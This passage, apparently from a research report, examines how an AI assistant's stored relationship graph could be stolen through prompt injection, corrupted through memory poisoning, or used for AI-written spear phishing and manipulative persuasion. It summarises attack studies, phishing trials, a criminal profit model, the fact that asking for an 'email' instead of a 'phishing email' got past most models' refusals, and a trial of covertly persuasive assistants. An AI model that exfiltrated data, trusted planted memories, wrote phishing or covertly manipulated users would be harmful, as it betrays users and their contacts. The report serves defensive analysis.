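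That advantage used to be large, but a finished graph now saves only a little money and time for a thief who already has the whole mailbox. Suppose Joan's mailbox holds 50,000 emails of 100 words each, or 5 million words. A person reading eight hours a day would need about two months to get through them. A language model would process them as roughly 7 million tokens (word fragments), which would cost about $7 at a price of $1 per million tokens. Current models can also do this kind of detective work, as Lermen and colleagues showed with an agent that identified people from their posts for a few dollars each.

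The graph still makes the theft easier because it is much smaller than the mailbox. If Joan's assistant kept a 200-word page on each of 300 contacts, the graph would come to 60,000 words, about an eightieth of the mailbox. In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the data left inside a web address, which can carry a few thousand characters at most. One address could carry Farah's page but not the two years of messages behind it.

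An assistant can also transfer large amounts of data. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to pack up the files it could see and send them to his own Google Drive. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes, which appeared to include memory files and the agent's logs. James was entitled to his own data, but his export shows that a thief who controlled the agent might have to do little work to steal it.

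A graph also contains information that the mailbox does not. Joan told her assistant about Ruth's loan in a chat, and no email mentions it. But a thief who relies on the graph also gets its mistakes, such as a fact attached to the wrong person, and has no original messages to check the graph against.

Preventing an assistant from keeping a relationship graph offers limited protection if the mailbox stays connected. In ShadowLeak, the victim's own agent searched the emails and picked out what to send, so the attacker did not need a finished graph or a copy of the mailbox.

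### Planting a false friend

An attacker who can write to the graph may gain more than one who can only read it. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an assistant to store false or hostile information that affects its later behaviour. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which ends with the task, a false memory stays until somebody finds it.

Suppose a stranger who calls himself Colin emails Joan, and hidden text in the email leads her assistant to record him as an auditor whom Graham trusts. Weeks later he emails again to ask for the team's leave dates. This email needs no hidden instructions, because the assistant looks him up, sees that he is trusted and sends him a list that includes Farah's Tuesdays. A system such as *EP-Mem*, which uses each contact's trust level to decide what they may be told, would make the same mistake if the attacker could change that level.

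*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) observes that attackers have an incentive to manipulate any stored information that shapes an assistant's later behaviour. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Microsoft did not establish how often these attempts worked. The companies' aim was marketing, but an entry vouching for Colin would likewise tell the assistant whom to trust.

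Experiments show that poisoning can work very well under favourable conditions. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, Dong and colleagues (2025) posed as ordinary users of agents with a shared memory and planted false records just by asking questions. More than 95% of their attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records corrupted over 70% of the later answers they targeted. In one test, a medical agent looked up the wrong patient.

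*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on a memory that already held genuine records, and it was much less effective. If the same is true of relationship graphs, an attacker would have trouble getting Joan's assistant to accept that Graham is no longer her manager, because hundreds of emails show that he is. A lie about Colin would be easier to plant, since the assistant has no information about him that could contradict it.

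The structure of a graph can also help the attacker. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang et al., 2025) found that graph-based retrieval resisted simple poisoning better than ordinary retrieval. Liang and colleagues then designed an attack around relationships that many questions depend on, and it succeeded up to 98% of the time. A false tie between Colin and Graham would likewise affect every decision about what Colin may know.

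None of these experiments used a graph of someone's friends and colleagues, but they suggest that an assistant should never raise its trust in a person based on that person's own messages. To follow this rule, the assistant needs to record where each claim came from, as *ComBodied Agents* proposes, and recognise when two email addresses belong to the same attacker.

### What each defence stops

Meta and other companies train their models to ignore injected instructions, and they add filters to catch them. Muse has a separate set of models for this, and Sheasha writes that Meta pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Filters reduce the number of successful attacks, but a criminal can send many emails for almost nothing. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and a criminal sends one to each of 100,000 users, 1,000 still get through. The Frontier Model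 Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes protections at several layers, from the model to the tools it uses. The table compares five protections that do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

| Defence | Hostile email or web page | Malware on the user's device | Theft from the provider's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gatekeeper | Blocks destinations it has no reason to allow | Little help if the malware can act as the user | No help |
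| Narrow permissions | Limit what the assistant can reach | Limit what a hijacked assistant can reach | Leave less to copy |
| Storage on the device | No help by itself | Can put the graph within the malware's reach | Leaves no graph there to copy |
| Key held only by the user | No help while the assistant is working | No help if the malware can use the app | Makes a copy unreadable |
| Short retention | Leaves less to take | Leaves less to take | Leaves less to copy |

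When Muse proposes an action, its gatekeeper, Sentinel, allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The two run separately, so an email that manipulates Muse does not automatically manipulate Sentinel. Sentinel adds the real password or token to a request only as it leaves the machine.

A gatekeeper that checks only where data is going can still approve a theft. The last step of EchoLeak went through a Microsoft service on the approved list, and attackers can have Google Drive accounts just as Joan does. To stop such a transfer, the gatekeeper would also have to check whose account is receiving the data and what the data is. NebuSec says each of Muse's controls worked as designed, yet its attack succeeded from start to finish. The separation helped somewhat, because the researchers needed two further flaws to get from Muse's compartment to Sentinel.

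Narrow permissions are the only one of these protections that Joan can set up by herself today. If she gives Muse access to her calendar for only one afternoon, to plan a trip, a hostile email that arrives the next day can't use Muse to read her calendar. The drawback is that an assistant with access this limited can't keep track of her friends, which is one of the main reasons to have it.

Storing the graph on the user's device and encrypting it with a user-held key both protect it from a thief who breaks into the provider, a serious threat because one break-in could expose millions of graphs. Neither does much against prompt injection, because the assistant has to read the graph unencrypted to use it. Even inside Muse Confidential VM, Meta's planned encrypted version, the assistant could send Joan's pages to whoever fooled it. On-device storage also makes the user responsible for security,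 and as Wardle's malware showed, a personal computer can be the easier target.

Short retention helps against every kind of theft, but only for information that has been fully deleted. If an assistant deleted facts about contacts after 90 days, a thief would miss Owen's old quarrels but still learn about Farah's current treatment. The assistant could also relearn deleted facts from a connected mailbox, as it can after Muse's "forget" command. A single time limit would work poorly, because Ruth's allergy should stay on file for life, while the deposit dispute could be deleted as soon as it is settled.

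The most direct protection against injection is to prevent the three conditions for theft from occurring together. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' text separate from internal material, and report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside email in certain contexts. For Joan, one process with no access to the graph could read a stranger's email and pass on only a proposed date, in a fixed format. A second process could then check the date against her calendar. Hidden instructions would never reach the part of the assistant that holds information about Farah, but that part would also miss anything else in the email that did not fit the format.

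## Phishing experiments: messages that use the target's relationships

The most obvious way for a thief to turn Joan's relationship graph into money or access is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get money, passwords or other information. Most phishing messages go out in bulk with the same text. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient, and a relationship graph holds much of the information needed to do this. Researchers have tested such messages using friend lists, public web pages and details that participants supplied, but no published trial has used a graph from an assistant.

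### A friend's name on the message

The most direct test of what a friendship adds to a phishing message is an attack that Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues staged on Indiana University students in April 2005, described in *Social Phishing* (2005; final journal version 2007). Their software copied public profiles from social networking sites and collected tens of thousands of friendships. They kept the people who also appeared in the university's address book and chose students aged 18 to 24, partly because of how much those students had disclosed online.

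The researchers sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend. Another 94 got the same message from an invented person with a university address. The email linked to a site that clearly wasn't the university's, with a form for their university username and password. In the friend group, 349 students (72%) entered valid details, compared with 15 (16%) in the stranger group. The site then displayed a false overload message, and some students came back more than 80 times.

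The 72% reflects more than a familiar name, because the researchers also forged the friend's email address. Jagatic and colleagues suggest that the control rate was fairly high partly because recipients trusted the stranger's university address. Nobody received a message with a friend's name and an outside address, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the address. A thief who hijacks Joan's assistant could use both by writing from her real account, while a thief with only a copy of her graph would have the names but might have to write from another address.

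Jagatic and colleagues also tried to test a message that appeared to have been forwarded by a friend from a group of friends. A coding error mixed up the names, so students received an email they had supposedly written themselves. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords.

The university's ethics committee had waived consent, because a warning would have changed how students behaved. The researchers checked passwords through the university's login service without storing them, and told everyone afterwards. Of the 1,731 people involved, 30 complained to the campus support centre and seven asked the researchers to exclude them. On a blog set up for comments, some called the experiment unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers fired. Most comments were supportive, but no commenter admitted to being fooled.

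The objection is strongest for the 810 people whose email addresses the researchers forged. They had only listed their friends publicly, and the experiment used their names to deceive those friends. Some of the 810 thought they had a computer virus and may have changed their passwords unnecessarily.

### Automating the research

The Indiana students all received much the same message. A language model can research each target and write a different one. An early test of this on people was Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then divided them at random into four groups:

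| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched, written and sent by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which could include the person's colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it described the right person but had little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else.

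The trial showed that AI could match human experts, but it did not show that personal details made the messages more effective. The experts sent all their recipients the same email, an invitation to join a research project, and it did as well as the messages that AI wrote for each person. With only about 25 people in each group, even a gap of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal report of the same experiment, not an independent replication.

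The clearest change was in cost. Researching a person and writing the email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the automated version cost about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimated what this would do to a criminal's profits. In simplified form, their model is:

profit per target = *p* × *q* × *m* − costs

Here *p* is the chance of a click, *q* is the share of clicks that lead to theft, and *m* is the amount stolen. For the AI emails, the researchers used 53.8% for *p*, 2.35% for *q* and $136 for *m*, which gives an expected $1.72 per target. Subtracting five cents for the email and nine cents for a minute of low-paid labour leaves $1.58. At that rate, a criminal would need about 10,200 targets to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building such a tool.

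The least reliable figure is *q*, which comes from legitimate online marketing. The click rate is also on the high side, because it comes from volunteers who were expecting marketing emails. If only 10% of people clicked, as in a much larger trial two years later, the profit would be about 18 cents per target and the criminal would need about 90,000 targets.

### Larger trials and an older group

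*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information for 4,010 of them. Small language models summarised this information and wrote an email from an invented sender, such as somebody at an academic conference.

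Of 3,310 people sent these personalised emails, 330 (10.0%) clicked. The rate for generic emails was about 4%, whether a person or an AI had written them. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target, using the same kinds of public sources, got 24 clicks from 99 people (24.2%).

Personalisation raised the click rate by a factor closer to 1.5 or 2 than to the almost 3 that Czybik and colleagues report. Their figure is too high because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less. Among employees who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the one written by hand. The corrected factor is still approximate, because these comparison groups had only about 300 people each.

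The emails were least effective against people with the longest profiles, whose click rate was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium ones. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and lose the details that made a message specific. This may be a weakness of small models rather than a general rule. Far stronger models are now available, and the human researcher's result suggests they could use the same facts much more effectively.

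*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails with offers such as a free coffee at a charity event. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. The emails were fairly generic and did not mention anyone the recipients knew, so the trial cannot show how much using a relationship would change the click rate. It also had no younger group for comparison.

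The closest recent test of relationship data was a survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), *Engineered Persuasion*. It asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, including the first name of a colleague and a project they shared. A model used these details to write simulated phishing emails, and participants said what they would do with each one. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the model was given only their workplace, 36.3% with their name, job title and responsibilities, and 43.0% with the colleague and the project.

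These trials measured different things:

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Less personal message | More personal message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | 581 students | Entered a valid password | 16% (stranger) | 72% (friend) |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers, mostly from universities | Clicked | 12% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older adults | Clicked at least once | 11% | Not tested |
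| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Clicked | About 4% | 10.0% |
| Francia and colleagues | 180 workers | Said they would click | 31.9% | 43.0% |

Only Jagatic and colleagues measured stolen passwords. A click usually gives a criminal nothing until the victim also types in a password, opens a file or sends money, and the profit model above assumes that only about 1 in 43 clicks yields anything. The settings also differ. The German employees had regular phishing training and were warned a week beforehand, which probably lowered their click rate. The American workers knew that every message was fake and had no real link to click. Personalisation helped in every trial that tested it, but its effect in a modern workplace looks much smaller than the Indiana result.

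### What a relationship graph supplies

A relationship graph could help with four parts of a deception: the sender, the pretext, the timing and a second person to invoke.

Phishing may work better when the apparent sender is less close to the target. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated phishing among 149 email users at Enron, a former American energy company, with language models playing both the attackers and the employees. The researchers measured how well the simulated employees told phishing from real email, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.621 when the attacker posed as a teammate, 0.563 for a direct manager, 0.524 for a contact in another department and 0.463 for a manager's manager.

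Real people may react differently, but the order makes sense. Teammates have other ways to talk, so an unusual email from one of them stands out, while people seldom question a senior manager. Joan's graph shows that she talks to her sister Ruth most days and deals with her manager, Graham, by email, so a thief who saw it would conclude that Graham is the safer person to imitate.

For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large American university. Emails that appeared to come from the recipient's own supervisor were among the most effective, even though their text was generic. GPT-4 wrote these emails about as well as a communications professional. Emails from each type of sender had a different subject, so the trial does not show how much of the effect came from the supervisor's name.

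A pretext is the story that makes a request seem reasonable. If a message in Joan's name mentioned the £2,000 loan, which few people know about, Ruth might take that as proof that Joan wrote it. People often use shared private knowledge to recognise one another, but this stops working once a stranger can read that knowledge in a file.

Wrong details make a message less convincing. One participant in Francia and colleagues' study became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because the participant never wrote any. In about two thirds of the comments on personal details, participants said that the details made a message more convincing, and in one third they said that the details made it less so. A mistake in the graph could therefore alert the target to the fraud.

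A thief could time the message by posing as Graham in January, when Joan is waiting for his decision on her promotion, or as Farah on a Tuesday when Farah has treatment and Joan would find it hard to ring her and check.

The graph also shows whom to mention. For a message to Graham, Joan's graph points to the finance director. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants said they would click on 47.3% of messages in which a named sender referred to their colleague, compared with 31.0% of those from a department. The model chose the sender, so this was not a controlled comparison. In the Enron simulation, the detection score fell from 0.734 to 0.604 when a second hijacked account sent a supporting message, but adding more accounts did not lower it further.

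### Writing to Joan and writing as Joan

A thief can use the graph to deceive Joan or the people who trust her. To deceive Joan, the thief must impersonate Graham, Ruth or Farah without access to their accounts, so the name and story may be right but the address will often look wrong. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, an unfamiliar sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

It can be easier to deceive Joan's contacts if the thief has taken over her assistant, as some of the attacks in the previous section would allow. The message then comes from her real address and can continue a conversation she began. The Indiana researchers imitated something close to this. Deceiving them instead of Joan also gives the thief far more targets, since she may have 300 contacts.

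The contacts are less able to protect themselves. Joan can disconnect her assistant or change her password if she notices something odd. Ruth sees only an ordinary email from her sister, and may not know that Joan's assistant has stored anything about the loan. If Ruth pays, she loses the money because of a security failure in an account she has never used.

### What criminals are known to do

Bethany and colleagues describe a real attack on the university they studied. Criminals took over seven accounts, targeted senior staff and tried to redirect payments to a foreign account. The response took more than 2,000 hours and cost about $73,500. The university's security team had also noticed that people who hijack accounts often write to recent contacts, especially a supervisor's direct reports. Criminals therefore already use relationships, which they can find in a stolen mailbox.

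Criminals also use AI. Heiding and Lermen cite an OpenAI report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks using its models, though that figure is not limited to phishing. Anthropic has described similar work. Reuters journalists who collaborated with Heiding and Lermen investigated compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals force abducted people to run scams with the help of language models. Providers can detect misuse only on their own services, so their reports would not include a criminal who runs a model privately, as Czybik and colleagues did.

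AI could also replace some of that forced labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied a scam in which a stranger builds up trust over weeks before asking for money. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, while 18% did what the human asked. The study was small, but it suggests that a model can keep up a false relationship in addition to exploiting a real one.

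Safeguards in the models stop some of this. In Heiding and Lermen's tests of six models, Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help with phishing. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of requests of at least one type. A model can't always recognise a phishing request, because a good phishing email may be worded exactly like an honest one. In the 2024 trial, asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email" got past most models' refusals.

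Official fraud figures don't show how much of the fraud involves AI. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. None of this evidence involves a relationship graph taken from an assistant.

### Whether criminals need the graph

Fraud on that scale is a reason to doubt that stolen graphs would change much, because criminals already make money from crude messages. Ho and colleagues, whose work Bethany and colleagues summarise, examined 113 million emails from 92 organisations. They found that most attackers with a hijacked account sent generic text, which still let them take over more accounts.

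Attackers can also do a lot with public information. The Indiana researchers needed only public friend lists, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also uses public social media data. In the German trial, having more public information did not help.

But personalisation no longer has to be very effective to be worth the cost. For about $3 per 100 emails, Czybik and colleagues gained three to five extra clicks on the like-for-like comparison, at a cost of 60 cents to $1 each. In the profit model that Heiding and colleagues used, a click is worth about $3.20, so a criminal would have reason to personalise even a mass campaign.

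Public information also leaves many people out. The German researchers found nothing online about 3,731 of the 7,741 employees, or 48%. An assistant's graph could describe many such people, because it draws on private messages.

A stolen graph would be more useful against a family or a small company, where one payment can be large, the thief has to sound like a particular person, and the private facts in the graph are hardest to find with a web search. It would probably add little to a campaign that sends the same offer to millions of people.

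### What recipients can do

The simplest defence is to check an unexpected request through a second channel. Ruth could ring Joan on a number she already has before sending any money. Replying to the suspicious email would not be a safe check, nor would texting Joan if a thief controls the assistant that answers her texts. None of these trials measured how much fraud such a call prevents. The advice is sound because it doesn't depend on spotting anything wrong with the message, but people follow it only if they already have some doubt.

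Personal details may also make people less likely to warn others. When participants in Francia and colleagues' study would not open the link, they would report the message 37% of the time for the least personal emails but 28% of the time for the most personal, which they would more often just delete. This matters at work because one report can help a security team remove the same message from other inboxes.

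Some sign-in methods protect people even after they have been fooled. A passkey is a digital key, stored on a person's phone or computer, that works only with the website it was created for. The false site in the Indiana experiment could not have used one. One-time codes are weaker, because a victim can type a code into a false site along with the password. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring more than a password for every critical service, so that one mistake does not give an attacker access to the whole account. None of these methods would stop Ruth from making a payment herself. In that case, the bank may be the last check. An 85-year-old man in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently had a payment to a real fraudster declined by his bank.

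Language models can also detect phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show that the filter would be usable in an ordinary inbox. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would be unusable there, yet it would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

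Other filters did much worse. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. Criminals can also test a message against a detector and rewrite it until it passes. A message from Joan's real account is even harder to catch, because neither the address nor the wording has to be unusual. Ruth's own assistant might do better, but it would need its own relationship graph showing that Joan never discusses money by email.

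Training has a modest effect at best. At the German university, between 5% and 7% of staff clicked on generic phishing in two exercises in 2024, and about 4% did in the later trial. Czybik and colleagues think growing awareness may explain the fall, but so may holidays and unused accounts. The same workforce still clicked on 10% of the personalised emails. At Indiana, technology students were the least likely to be deceived, but about a third still gave their passwords to a site they thought a friend had sent them.

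## Persuasion experiments: does personal knowledge change more minds?

Besides deceiving Joan with a phishing email, someone who holds her relationship graph could try to change her beliefs or choices, such as how she votes, what she buys, or whether she presses her sister Ruth to repay the £2,000. Fears about this kind of persuasion combine three claims: that language models can persuade people, that personal data makes them more persuasive, and that knowing a person's relationships makes them more persuasive still. Experiments strongly support the first claim, the evidence on the second is mixed, and no known trial has tested the third.

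### Persuasion and manipulation

Honest persuasion gives people reasons to weigh for themselves, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for example by hiding the persuader's aim or pressing them when they are upset. Lying is manipulative, but a true statement can be too. Suppose a provider sets up Joan's assistant to sell life insurance. The assistant could compare prices and explain the cover, or it could wait until her friend Farah has had bad news from the hospital and then remark that anyone can fall ill. The remark is true, and the assistant would know when to make it only because it keeps a page on Farah.

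*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's manipulative efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do) separately from its propensity (how often it tries to manipulate them). A model that often tries but does it clumsily may do less harm than one that rarely tries but succeeds. Most persuasion trials measure only how much people's beliefs or behavior changed, so a large effect doesn't show whether the model persuaded them fairly.

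In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI agent tried to move participants towards a negative belief on one of eight topics. Participants who only talked to the agent moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those whose interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation moved only 3.3 points. Most of the agent's influence therefore seems to have depended on people not noticing its methods, although the alerts may also have made them warier in general.

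### How well models persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the main task, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in a text chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

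The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI beat them by another 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

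The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

### The dispute over personal data

In politics, personalisation is called microtargeting, which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica made notorious. Few researchers had tried it with language models before 2025. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation. Two prominent studies from that year seemed to disagree about whether it works.

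For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged 600 online debates involving 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after ten minutes of debate.

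GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human without them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

An 81.2% rise in the odds does not mean that 81.2% more people changed their minds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The odds ratio here is 1.812. Its effect depends on where a person starts:

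| Chance of agreement before | Odds | Odds × 1.812 | Chance afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.095 | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.453 | 31.2% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.812 | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 16.31 | 94.2% | 4.2 |

The row for 50% also explains the 64.4% figure that news reports often repeated. When two debaters are not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data is the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time.

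*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers reported the average change in points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

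The experiments tested three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the participant's opinion and their written reasons for it, another trained models on personal data, and the third used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently differed by 3.50 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

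### What reconciles the two studies

The conflict is now much smaller, because an error in the debate study has been corrected. The study's 81.2% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it combines the effect of the six facts with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. The effect of the facts alone is the difference between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them, which Salvi and colleagues originally reported as statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that result. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in the odds, with an interval from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise.

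That interval is wide enough to include the larger study's result. In the debate study's simpler analysis, personalised GPT-4 led humans by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 100-point scale. If the facts account for the same share of this lead as they do of the logarithm of the odds ratio, they add about 6 points, with a possible range from slightly below zero to about 12. This conversion is rough, but it shows that an effect of 0.43 points fits both sets of data. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to tell a small benefit from a large one.

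Personal data may also have helped more in the debates because the model had less room to argue. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In the larger study, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation when told to use information. Knowing that the reader is a retired teacher could help a model choose an argument when it has only two sentences, but a model that can make 25 claims will probably include a good one anyway. Neither study varied length and personal data together, so this remains a guess.

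The six facts were basic, but poor data can't fully explain the small effect in the larger study. A participant's own reasons for an opinion are about as useful to a persuader as anything on a person page, yet models that had those reasons gained less than a point in persuasion.

### Trials from 2026

Personal facts may matter more when they bear on the decision. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug-company shares that were about equally good. Each person then discussed the shares with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Participants could change their own rankings. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their demographic details and values without changing the recommendation or the evidence behind it.

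Of the people who heard fitted arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Fitted arguments about doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. People who heard fitted arguments said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct, so a provider that checked only those ratings would have missed the change in their decisions.

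The study is small, but it fits some older research. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health advice changed behaviour more when it was tailored to the reader. Someone's age and values are more relevant to their diet or savings than to whether a tax policy works.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found the opposite. Its 407 participants faced a fictional scenario in which an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The assistant that was neither warm nor personalized was the most persuasive. Because the scenario was invented, participants had no prior opinions or knowledge for the assistant to build on, which may have made personalization seem out of place.

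Neither trial lasted long enough to test a memory that builds up over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. They randomly gave each person a model with no personal information, one with a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or one with summaries of the person's earlier conversations.

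Memory made little difference to most of the results. People felt closer to the model as the days passed, but no faster when it had memory. At the end, the researchers tested whether participants would accept a model's suggestions for new uses of a household object. Those whose model had memory accepted no more impossible ideas than the others. They accepted about half a suggestion more when the ideas were plausible, but this comparison was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the difference could easily be chance.

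After the opening session, participants with either kind of personalised model were less inclined to take its advice. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the instruction to personalise may have caused this by itself.

Another result from the same trial matters more for relationship graphs. People disclosed more about themselves each day, and the number of disclosures grew faster when the model had memory. This finding was also exploratory, but it suggests a loop in which Joan talks more about Ruth because the assistant remembers her, and the assistant then collects more information about Ruth.

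### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The most realistic trial so far is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences written by their previous assistant. Everyone used the new assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

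The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into two groups for eight weeks. The first group had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The second group had the ordinary assistant. At the end, some people in the second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside a survey.

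Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the uncertainty interval extended down to zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. In a vote on the policy, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 voter in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

The hidden campaign had few chances to persuade people. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the assistant did raise it, it spent a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimated that people who received at least one such argument shifted their views by only about 0.09 points.

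Users of the persuasive assistant were also somewhat more likely to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a very small return.

Every group could bring a summary from a previous assistant, so the trial does not measure what personal knowledge added. It does show that familiarity and some knowledge of the user were not enough to make passing remarks very persuasive. The same assistant was more persuasive when the topic was certain to come up. In the trial's third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with it. A version instructed to be positive about social media had about five times the effect of the later hidden campaign, and more than half of that effect remained after three weeks.

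People talk about their family and colleagues much more often than about basic income. These voters were protected because an assistant had few openings to influence them. Joan would have less protection, since she may mention Ruth or her manager, Graham, every day, giving an assistant frequent chances to influence how she treats them.

### How influence travels between friends

The best evidence that people influence others through their relationships comes from a Facebook experiment that predates chatbots. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested three versions of the news feed on American adults who used the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked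 it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users with public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect. The faces therefore seem to account for the whole increase. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points.

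The message also affected people through their friends. For each close friend who saw the message with faces, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. That is only slightly more than the researchers would have expected by chance. They found no such effect on voting from other friends, who made up 93% of the friendships. They estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

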